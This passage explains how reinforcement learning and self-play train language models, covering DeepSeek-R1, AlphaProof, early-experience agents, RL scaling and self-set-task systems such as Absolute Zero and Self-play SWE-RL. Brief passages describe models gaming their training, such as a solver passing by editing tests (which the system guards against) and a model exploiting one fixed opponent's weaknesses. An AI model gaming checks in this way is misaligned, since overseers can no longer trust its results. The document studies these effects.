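R1-Zero saw many human demonstrations of reasoning during pretraining, though it was given none afterwards. According to the appendices to *DeepSeek-R1*, the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. People also supplied most of the questions and answer keys.

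Some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have learned its reasoning from them. To check, the DeepSeek team applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction tuning. So text leaked from OpenAI's reasoning models can't fully explain R1-Zero's ability to reason.

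Guo and colleagues' early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, these models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. The team concluded that the method needs a large enough base model, but Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, even though it was no larger. It probably improved because its specialised training in mathematics had made correct solutions more common at the start, as the exploration argument would predict.

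The DeepSeek-R1 paper compares reinforcement learning with imitation. A general 32-billion-parameter base model reached 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate examples from R1, the finished model. If a stronger model is available, imitating it can take less compute and give better results.

### Why the released model put human examples back

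R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. Because it had trained only on reasoning tasks, it was also poor at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in several stages.

Human annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model followed these examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. It then did another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. The partly trained model had generated roughly 600,000 of these, which were reasoning examples filtered for correctness, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. A last round of reinforcement learning combined automated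 checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After rewritten examples | After first RL | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest), % | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
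| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers), win rate % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The human-style examples lowered the model's score by 19 points on AIME and 30 on the Chinese contest, but the model became much better at following instructions. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss on AIME. On the Chinese contest, R1's score remained below R1-Zero's.

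The initial drop gives only weak support to the worry that human patterns hold a model back. Guo and colleagues blame it on the small number of rewritten examples, and R1 ended up far ahead of R1-Zero in programming. They added the examples mainly for commercial reasons, because users preferred reasoning they could follow, but they acknowledge in the appendices that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have had potential beyond current human ways of thinking.

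AIME 2024 also took place before the base model's data cutoff of July 2024, and DeepSeek's filter for leaked questions couldn't catch paraphrases. R1's score of 75% on AIME 2025 is better evidence that it could solve new problems, because that contest took place after R1 was trained.

The method spread quickly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun said that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

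### AlphaProof

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they are hard to check. AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the system as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess and shogi.

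People have written very little formal mathematics for AlphaProof to practise on. It started with about 100,000 proofs, so DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini model to produce more material by translating ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. The model translated about a million problems, and Nature Asia reports that this produced 80 million formal statements. If both figures describe the same collection, each problem yielded about 80 formal versions on average.

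The translation supplies only the statement, and AlphaProof has to find the proof. It searches through possible steps in Lean and tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. This makes translation errors much less harmful. A badly translated problem may be false or may differ from what its author meant, but it is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can learn from by proving or disproving it. AlphaProof trains on each proof that Lean accepts, which helps it solve harder problems.

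DeepMind continued this training during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious contest for school students. AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and learned from the ones it could prove, until it found a full solution to the original. This is a practical way to address the exploration problem, because success on related problems can raise a system's chances of solving a target it almost never solves.

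AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

The comparison with human contestants favours the AI system, because people translated the contest problems into Lean for it by hand. It also took up to three days to solve some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither advantage casts doubt on the proofs, since Lean checked them.

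AlphaProof relied on people for its pretraining text, its first proofs, most of its problems and Lean's library of formal mathematics. The human examples helped it get started, but its own proofs didn't have to resemble them, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof.

### Agents that learn from what happens

Running code provides a similar check for agents that write software. In one set of tasks for R1, the model received a description of a bug from a real GitHub project, the faulty code, and failing tests. It had to find and fix the fault so that all the tests passed. Because this reward is grounded, any working fix would count, including one the original programmers hadn't thought of.

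Rewarding a model for code that passes tests still requires someone to produce good tests. For programming-contest problems whose tests weren't public, DeepSeek had one of its models write programs that generated test cases. The team used correct human solutions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed errors in incorrect solutions. The human work was used to check the tests rather than to show the model how to program.

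Tests on real software can also be slow, so Guo and colleagues held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the conventionally trained model built on the same base. The gain was much smaller than in programming contests.

Many other environments don't show whether an agent has succeeded. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way for agents to learn in such environments without any reward in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*.

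The researchers start with expert demonstrations, each pairing a situation with the action the expert took. In each situation, the agent also proposes several other actions. The researchers carry these out and record what happens. For example, if the agent enters an invalid date while booking a flight, the next page shows an error message.

One method, implicit world modelling, trains the agent to predict what follows from each action. If $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ what the agent sees next, training minimises

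$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

This is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the target text is what the environment produced in response to the agent's action, not something people wrote for training. The agent then trains on the expert demonstrations as usual.

The other method, self-reflection, has the model compare the results of its own action and the expert's, then explain in writing why the expert's choice was better. Suppose a shopper with a \$20 budget wants a shirt. The expert clicks on a blue one for \$15, and the model proposes a red one for \$30. The model might explain that the red shirt is over budget. It then learns to produce the explanation along with the expert's action.

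Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three small models in eight environments, and both beat plain imitation every time. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as success rates in per cent:

| Environment | Before training | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
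| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On WebShop, an agent with early experience needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat an agent that imitated all of them, and on ALFWorld it needed half. The agent needed to see the actual results of alternative actions. When a model explained the expert's actions without observing any alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

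However, the expert still sets the standard. The self-reflection prompt assumes that the expert's action was better, so if the agent finds an even better one, the model will tend to argue that it was worse. World modelling doesn't have this bias, because an error message is a fact whatever the expert did, but an agent trained this way also finishes by imitating the expert. Early experience reduces the number of demonstrations an agent needs and makes it better at handling unfamiliar situations, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a new strategy over the expert's.

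A reward can supply that reason. Zhang and colleagues added GRPO in three environments that could score results automatically. Agents with early experience ended with higher scores than those that had only imitated demonstrations. A model trained with GRPO alone, without demonstrations or early experience, did worst in all three environments, and its training was unstable. The zero in the WebShop row above suggests why. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the experiment can't show whether a poor start limits how well a model can eventually perform or only delays its progress.

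### One bit per attempt

Pass-or-fail rewards have a price. However long a rollout is, its result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This gives 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.72 bits at 20% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A model that nearly always fails therefore learns very little from each failure, which is the exploration problem again.

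Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of text provides about 3 bits of information. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before receiving a pass-or-fail reward, which provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. For an agent that writes a million tokens on one task, the difference is 3 million times. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning generally provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training.

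These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that actual learning may differ. Partial credit can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also much more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a program works, but usually not to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. World modelling also partly avoids the limit, because the agent can learn from every token of the page that its action produces.

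Even so, the comparison helps explain why developers usually start with pretraining and then add reinforcement learning. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge efficiently, and reinforcement learning teaches it, less efficiently, which uses of that knowledge succeed. Ord suspects that as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, models will become very good at the tasks they are trained on without improving as much at others.

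R1-Zero only partly fits this prediction. Compared with its base model, it gained 62 points on AIME but under 2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and it got worse at following instructions. But it also gained 10 points on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, which its reasoning tasks didn't target.

### How far more computing goes

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what additional reinforcement learning buys. They found that the success rate $R_C$ after an amount of computing $C$ follows an S-shaped curve:

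$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the level where the curve flattens out, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its limit is 60%, and $B$ is 2. It reaches 45% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 54% with twice as much computing, 58% with four times as much, and only 59.7% with ten times as much.

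Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They tested the model on the same kind of problems it was trained on, so the curve doesn't directly measure how well the model's skills carry over to new areas.

The limit $A$ applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and developers can raise it. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the limit from 52% to 61%. It also helped to use longer answers and larger batches, and to drop questions that the model had already mastered or whose rollouts had all succeeded or all failed. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Many other popular adjustments got the model to its limit faster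 without raising it much.

Reinforcement learning initially used little computing compared with pretraining (3.75% as much for R1-Zero), so it had a lot of room to grow. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased the computing it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But such growth soon becomes expensive, because a 27-fold increase from R1-Zero's level would bring reinforcement learning to the same amount of computing as pretraining.

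In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that this will become a serious constraint. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing power when it answers. For R1-Zero, a 10,000-fold increase would cost 375 times as much as pretraining. He expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to come from longer answers, which make each use of a model more expensive.

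Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises two objections to Ord's argument. The first is that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 10,000. The second is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. This is compatible with much of Ord's argument, because each advance beyond the best current model can still cost far more than the last, even as existing abilities become cheaper.

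## The case for letting models set their own tasks

RLVR grades answers automatically, but people still supplied most of the problems used to train DeepSeek R1 and AlphaProof. Supporters of task-setting self-play think a model can supply the problems too.

One reason to let models set their own tasks is that a fixed set of problems becomes too easy as the model improves, so someone has to keep finding harder ones with reliable answers. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that even tasks from real software projects can mislead a model unless people check them carefully, which is why a human-checked version of SWE-bench exists.

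The other reason is exploration. In ordinary RLVR, a model explores different solutions to problems that someone else picked. Zhao and colleagues want it to explore different problems as well, and to find the ones that teach it most. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a similar idea in the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another to answer.

A model that writes its own tasks needs correct answers to questions that nobody has answered before. It also has to avoid questions that are too easy or impossible.

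### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

In Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model acts as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. Every task comes from a triplet of a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to supply the correct answer.

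Suppose it writes this program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total -= 1
    return total
```

The program adds up the even numbers and subtracts 1 for each odd one. With the input [4, 7, 10, 3], the running total goes 4, 3, 13, 12, so the output is 12. The system can hide any of the three parts and ask the solver for it:

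- Predict the output. The solver sees the program and [4, 7, 10, 3], and has to answer 12.
- Find an input. The solver sees the program and the output 12. Python runs the program on whatever the solver suggests and accepts any input that gives 12, so [12] is as good as the original.
- Write the program. Here the proposer takes an existing program and adds several new inputs and a short description. The solver sees the description and half of the input–output pairs, perhaps [2, 2] → 4 and [5] → −1. Its program must also give the right results for the hidden pairs, such as an empty list → 0. A program that only memorised the visible pairs would fail.

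Before a new program becomes a task, the system runs it in Python to check that it returns something without errors. The system rejects programs that use certain packages that could damage the computer. It also runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, because a program that behaves randomly has no single right answer.

Valid triplets go into a store, which begins with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Each time the proposer writes a program, its prompt includes some earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different. The resulting programs performed tasks ranging from string manipulation to finding a triangle's area with Heron's formula.

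In one task that the model set itself, the solver had to find a list of numbers and a target that would make a program return 1. It tried [1, 2], traced the program step by step, found that it failed, and tried several more lists before settling on [2, −1, 1]. The proposer had used a different list, but this one also returned 1 when the program was run in Python. Answers to this type of task lengthened most during training, probably because they rely on trial and error.

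### Paying for the right difficulty

To measure how hard a new task is, the system has the solver attempt it several times. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 tries, the proposer earns a reward of 0.75. It earns 0.125 for 7 successes and nothing for 0 or 8. Without the zero for complete failure, the proposer could earn the highest reward by setting impossible tasks.

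The formula seems to favour tasks that the solver gets right only once in 8 tries, which pay 0.875. But the proposer can't control the solver's luck, and a very hard task usually produces no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's average reward is

$$(1-q) - (1-q)^n$$

If the solver attempts each task 8 times, the proposer's expected reward is 0.07 for a task with a 1% success rate, 0.53 at 12.5% and 0.50 at 50%. The reward is highest, at 0.65, when the success rate is about 26%, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

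The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails Python's checks also counts as badly formatted. Both roles share parameters, so training on either reward changes both. The system compares rewards within each of the six combinations of role and task type, whereas GRPO compares them within each question.

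### How well it worked

Zhao and colleagues started from three coding models in the Qwen2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested each one on three sets of coding problems and six of mathematics problems, and averaged the two subjects:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
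| 7B coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14B coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

Larger models gained more. Most of the gain was in mathematics (7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, from the smallest model to the largest), although all the training tasks were about code. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the models learned to reason more generally.

It probably is, but the coding models also started with low mathematics scores. The general 7B model from the same family is a useful comparison. Self-play raised its overall score from 39.8 to 46.8, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 46.7, so self-set tasks did about as well on these tests as the developer's conventional training. That is impressive for a method with no labelled examples, but it also suggests that almost any reasonable training would have brought out plenty of ability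 the base model already had.

The main comparison is with models trained on problems curated by people. The Absolute Zero Reasoner that started from the 7B coding model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points more than the best of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had started from the general 7B model and trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. When the Absolute Zero Reasoner started from the same general model, it scored 1.8 points less than Open-Reasoner-Zero. The coding version led rivals that also started from the coding model by 6.1 points.

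The self-taught 7B coder led in coding by only 0.3 points, too little to mean much. In mathematics, three models trained on curated mathematics problems beat it, the best by 45.8 to 39.1. Its main advantage was in transferring what it learned to mathematics. Training on tasks it set itself raised its mathematics score by 15.2 points, while models trained on human coding problems gained an average of just 0.65.

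Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model, benefited less. Its score rose from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 after training on human problems. Some of its reasoning during self-play was also worrying.

### Labelling by majority vote

Python can supply answers only when the task is a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by taking a vote among its Solver's answers. Its proposer, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems in ordinary language. The Challenger and the Solver start as copies of one base model and train in turn.

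The Challenger goes first. For each question that it writes, the Solver gives 10 answers, and the most common answer becomes the label. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agree with the label, the Challenger earns

$$r = 1 - 2\,\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

less a penalty if the question's wording is close to that of others in the batch. Say five answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 9. The label is 12, half the answers agree, and the Challenger earns the full reward of 1. If nine answers had agreed, it would have earned 0.2. Huang and colleagues chose a peak at one half because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, is largest there, and earlier theory ties that variance to how much the Solver can learn.

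After five training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those for which 3 to 7 of the 10 answers match the label, which also removes many ambiguous questions. The Solver then trains on them for 15 steps with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. Then the next round begins.

Nothing in this process checks that 12 is right. If the correct answer was 15, the Solver learns a mistake. To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. They also graded the Solver's own answers:

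| Round | Labels that were correct | Accuracy of the Solver that voted on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 48% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 45% |

Label accuracy fell partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the end of the first round scored 59% on that round's questions but 47% on the third round's.

The right-hand column helps explain how a model can improve with labels this poor. A majority vote is more accurate than a typical single answer, just as low temperature made the imitation-trained chess models stronger than their teachers. A Solver that learned to give the majority answer every time would move from the accuracy on the right towards that on the left. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another, but if most attempts make the same mistake, training reinforces it.

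The exact figures depend on the grader. When Gemini graded the labels for the 4-billion-parameter model, their accuracy fell from 71.0% in the first round to 56.2% in the second, 48.8% in the third and 42.2% in the fourth, when the model's scores also dropped.

Over three rounds, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests by 6.5 points, and that of the 8B version by 5.5. Training the 4B model on human-labelled problems instead gave an average only 0.6 points higher than R-Zero's. Using R-Zero first and then training on labelled problems beat training on labelled problems alone by 2.35 points.

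Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Label accuracy in the first round dropped from 71.0% to 63.4%, and the model's scores peaked after that round. They suspect a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because Python supplies its answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports a similar pattern across the field. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement where the checks are more reliable.

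### Learning by playing games

The rules of a game determine who won, so no vote or answer key is needed. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a two-player game with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A single model plays both sides. It writes out its reasoning before each move and gets its reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

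One side of a game often has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe, so SPIRAL subtracts the recent average for that game and side from each result. If the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on other tests fell.

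After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5, though none of the tests involved games. Its score on AMC, a US school mathematics contest, rose from 42.4 to 61.6. Liu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which raised the average only to 39.7.

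Liu and colleagues think that games such as tic-tac-toe help models with algebra because they teach habits of reasoning. A poker player holding the jack, the lowest card, might work out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two. A model can use the same case-by-case approach on an equation, trying $n = 0$, then 1, then 2. GPT-4.1 found case analysis in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values transferred less well, appearing in 78% of games but 28% of solutions.

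These percentages don't show where the model learned the habits, since careful mathematics involves case analysis anyway. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did. A game with three cards can't teach much knowledge, so the training probably strengthened reasoning that the base model could already do. Consistent with this, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1 gained only 1.4 points from SPIRAL.

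### What an improving opponent adds

Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and compared its win rate with that of the self-play model, which they measured against its own version from 16 steps earlier:

| Training step | Wins against the fixed opponent | Wins against its own earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
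| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The fixed opponent was too strong at first, and a model that loses every game gets no information about which moves were better. By the end, the model trained against this opponent was winning most games, but its scores on the reasoning tests had levelled off below those of the self-play model.

Lack of information can't explain that plateau, since a game with a 62.5% chance of winning still provides 0.95 bits. Liu and colleagues argue that the model was exploiting weaknesses it had found in this one opponent. An opponent that keeps learning stops losing to the same strategy.

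The problems in a fixed set don't get harder as the solver improves, and a shortcut that works on them will keep working. Competition against an improving opponent keeps the difficulty close to the solver's level and makes old shortcuts fail. A model that proposes tasks can do something similar if it gets less reward for tasks the solver has mastered.

A steady win rate of 50% against its recent self doesn't prove that a model is improving, because a model that had stopped learning would also break even. The evidence has to come from outside tests. Small games also limit how much a model can learn. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and two perfect players can't improve by playing each other.

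### Breaking and repairing real software

Wei and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, think self-play that starts from almost nothing is too confined. They imagine a person who can learn only by using a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of Python and still not know what real software projects contain. Wei and colleagues therefore let their model practise on real codebases.

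Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, gives one 32-billion-parameter model two roles. As the bug injector, it receives a project with the software needed to run it, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. It has to explore the code, work out how to test it, and produce a package containing:

- a change to the code that introduces a bug
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
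- a program that reads the test results
- a change that removes or weakens tests so that the bug escapes them.

Real bugs often survive because no existing test catches them, and the last item imitates this. Reversing that item also specifies precisely what the repaired code must do.

The system runs the package to check it. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of those must fail once the bug is in place, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. The system then restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file had nothing to do with the bug, and the system rejects the package.

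The same model then acts as the solver and receives the broken project and the reversed test change. The system deletes the project's version history, because it contains the original code, and restores the original test files before grading so that the solver can't pass by editing them. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. If a repair fails, the half-repaired code can become a new bug for another attempt, which produces tangled faults like those programmers create by accident.

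The injector's reward is adapted from Absolute Zero's:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the package fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug that the solver fixes in 2 of 8 tries earns the injector a reward of 0.55. A valid bug that is too easy or too hard to be useful still earns slightly more than an invalid one, so the injector can learn to write working bugs before it learns to make them suitably hard.

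Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained a second copy on the same projects with ordinary RLVR, using bug descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play model stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. This is a stronger comparison than the one for Absolute Zero, because both models had the same starting point and training settings. The benchmarks also describe bugs in ordinary English, and only the RLVR copy had trained on such descriptions.

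The result shows that a model doesn't need human bug reports when it has software written by people to work with. People also wrote the tests that the injector builds on.

### Questions for a search agent

Many useful questions are about facts, which a model can't settle by running code. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) gave both the proposer and the solver a search engine over Wikipedia. The proposer reads passages and writes a question with a short answer that the passages support. Questions take from one to four linked steps to answer. A two-step question might require finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace.

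The solver tries each question five times. The proposer's difficulty reward is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds, falls with each further success, and is zero when none or all five succeed. If no attempt matches the proposer's answer, that answer may be wrong, so giving no reward in that case also discourages bad questions, though it doesn't catch all of them.

Each attempt at a question is slow because it involves search, and testing a question takes several attempts. With standard GRPO, the model would write 4 versions of each question and test each one 4 times, for a total of 20 rollouts. Dr. Zero needs only 6 because it writes one question, tests it 5 times, and compares the question's reward with those of other questions that need the same number of steps.

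On seven sets of factual questions, the 3-billion-parameter version of Dr. Zero gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human questions. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 37.2% and 38.4%. A version of R-Zero with search added scored 25.6% at 3 billion parameters. At that size, Dr. Zero did better than Search-R1 on all three sets of single-step questions but worse on all four sets that required several steps, so human questions still seem to be better practice for linking facts together.

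### Does the proposer need its reward?

A proposer that learns to find the right difficulty is central to the argument for self-set tasks, but experimental results differ on how much this learning matters. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer without training it, the overall score of their general 7B model fell by only 1.4 points. Wei and colleagues found almost no difference when they rewarded their bug injector for any valid bug, regardless of difficulty. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the injector much.

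In R-Zero, by contrast, using an untrained Challenger lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 4.9 points, but the 8B model's by only 1.6. The effect was larger in *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which extends R-Zero by giving the solver a Python tool and rewarding the proposer for tasks that make the solver use it. Without training for the proposer, the mathematics average fell from 58.2 to 46.8.

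The most likely explanation is that Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL use one model as both proposer and solver. Training the solver therefore also changes the proposer, so the tasks can keep up with the solver even without a reward for difficulty. R-Zero and Agent0 use separate models, so an untrained proposer does not improve as the solver does. Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept inventing new ones.

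The proposer's prompt may matter as much as its reward. Removing the earlier triplets from Absolute Zero's prompts lowered its score by 3.0 points, about twice the drop from leaving the proposer untrained. When simply asked to add a bug, the injector in Self-play SWE-RL ended up making trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. It produced better practice when asked to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

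*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of 1,000 tasks written by each of several recent models, using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0. When the prompts drew on a pool of 175 existing instructions, the score reached 29.1, higher than the pool's own score of 20.0. A small set of examples can therefore lead a model to invent a much wider range of tasks than it would on its own, including kinds that the examples don't cover.

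## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only bring out existing ones?

In several of the self-play results, the models may have improved only because training brought out abilities that their base models already had. The same doubt applies to RLVR in general. If reinforcement learning only makes a model match its existing best work more reliably, the mostly human text used in pretraining still limits what the model can do, even when no person labels anything afterwards. Training can raise that limit if it builds abilities that the base model lacked.

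Ordinary test scores rise whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones. To tell the two apart, researchers give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds.

### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.5%, and most people who tested it would conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. But its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts, is about 72%, and its pass@1,024 is over 99%. These figures come from the formula for a group of rollouts, $1-(1-p)^k$, with $p = 0.005$. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

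To measure it, researchers usually make more attempts than they need. If they make $n$ attempts and $c$ are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one correct attempt is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 1 of 4 attempts is correct, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it has failed every attempt so far. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical rule of thumb that after $n$ failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. A model that fails 128 times in a row might therefore succeed up to about 2.3% of the time.

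Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. For example, on a benchmark with two problems, a base model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time. After training, those rates might be 95% and 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 48% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 86% | 51% |

The trained model is three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it almost never solves the second problem, and the base model overtakes it at nine attempts. Wang and colleagues think that base models overtake real trained models in the same way, because training pushes the success rate towards 100% on some problems and lowers it on others.

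### The sceptics' evidence

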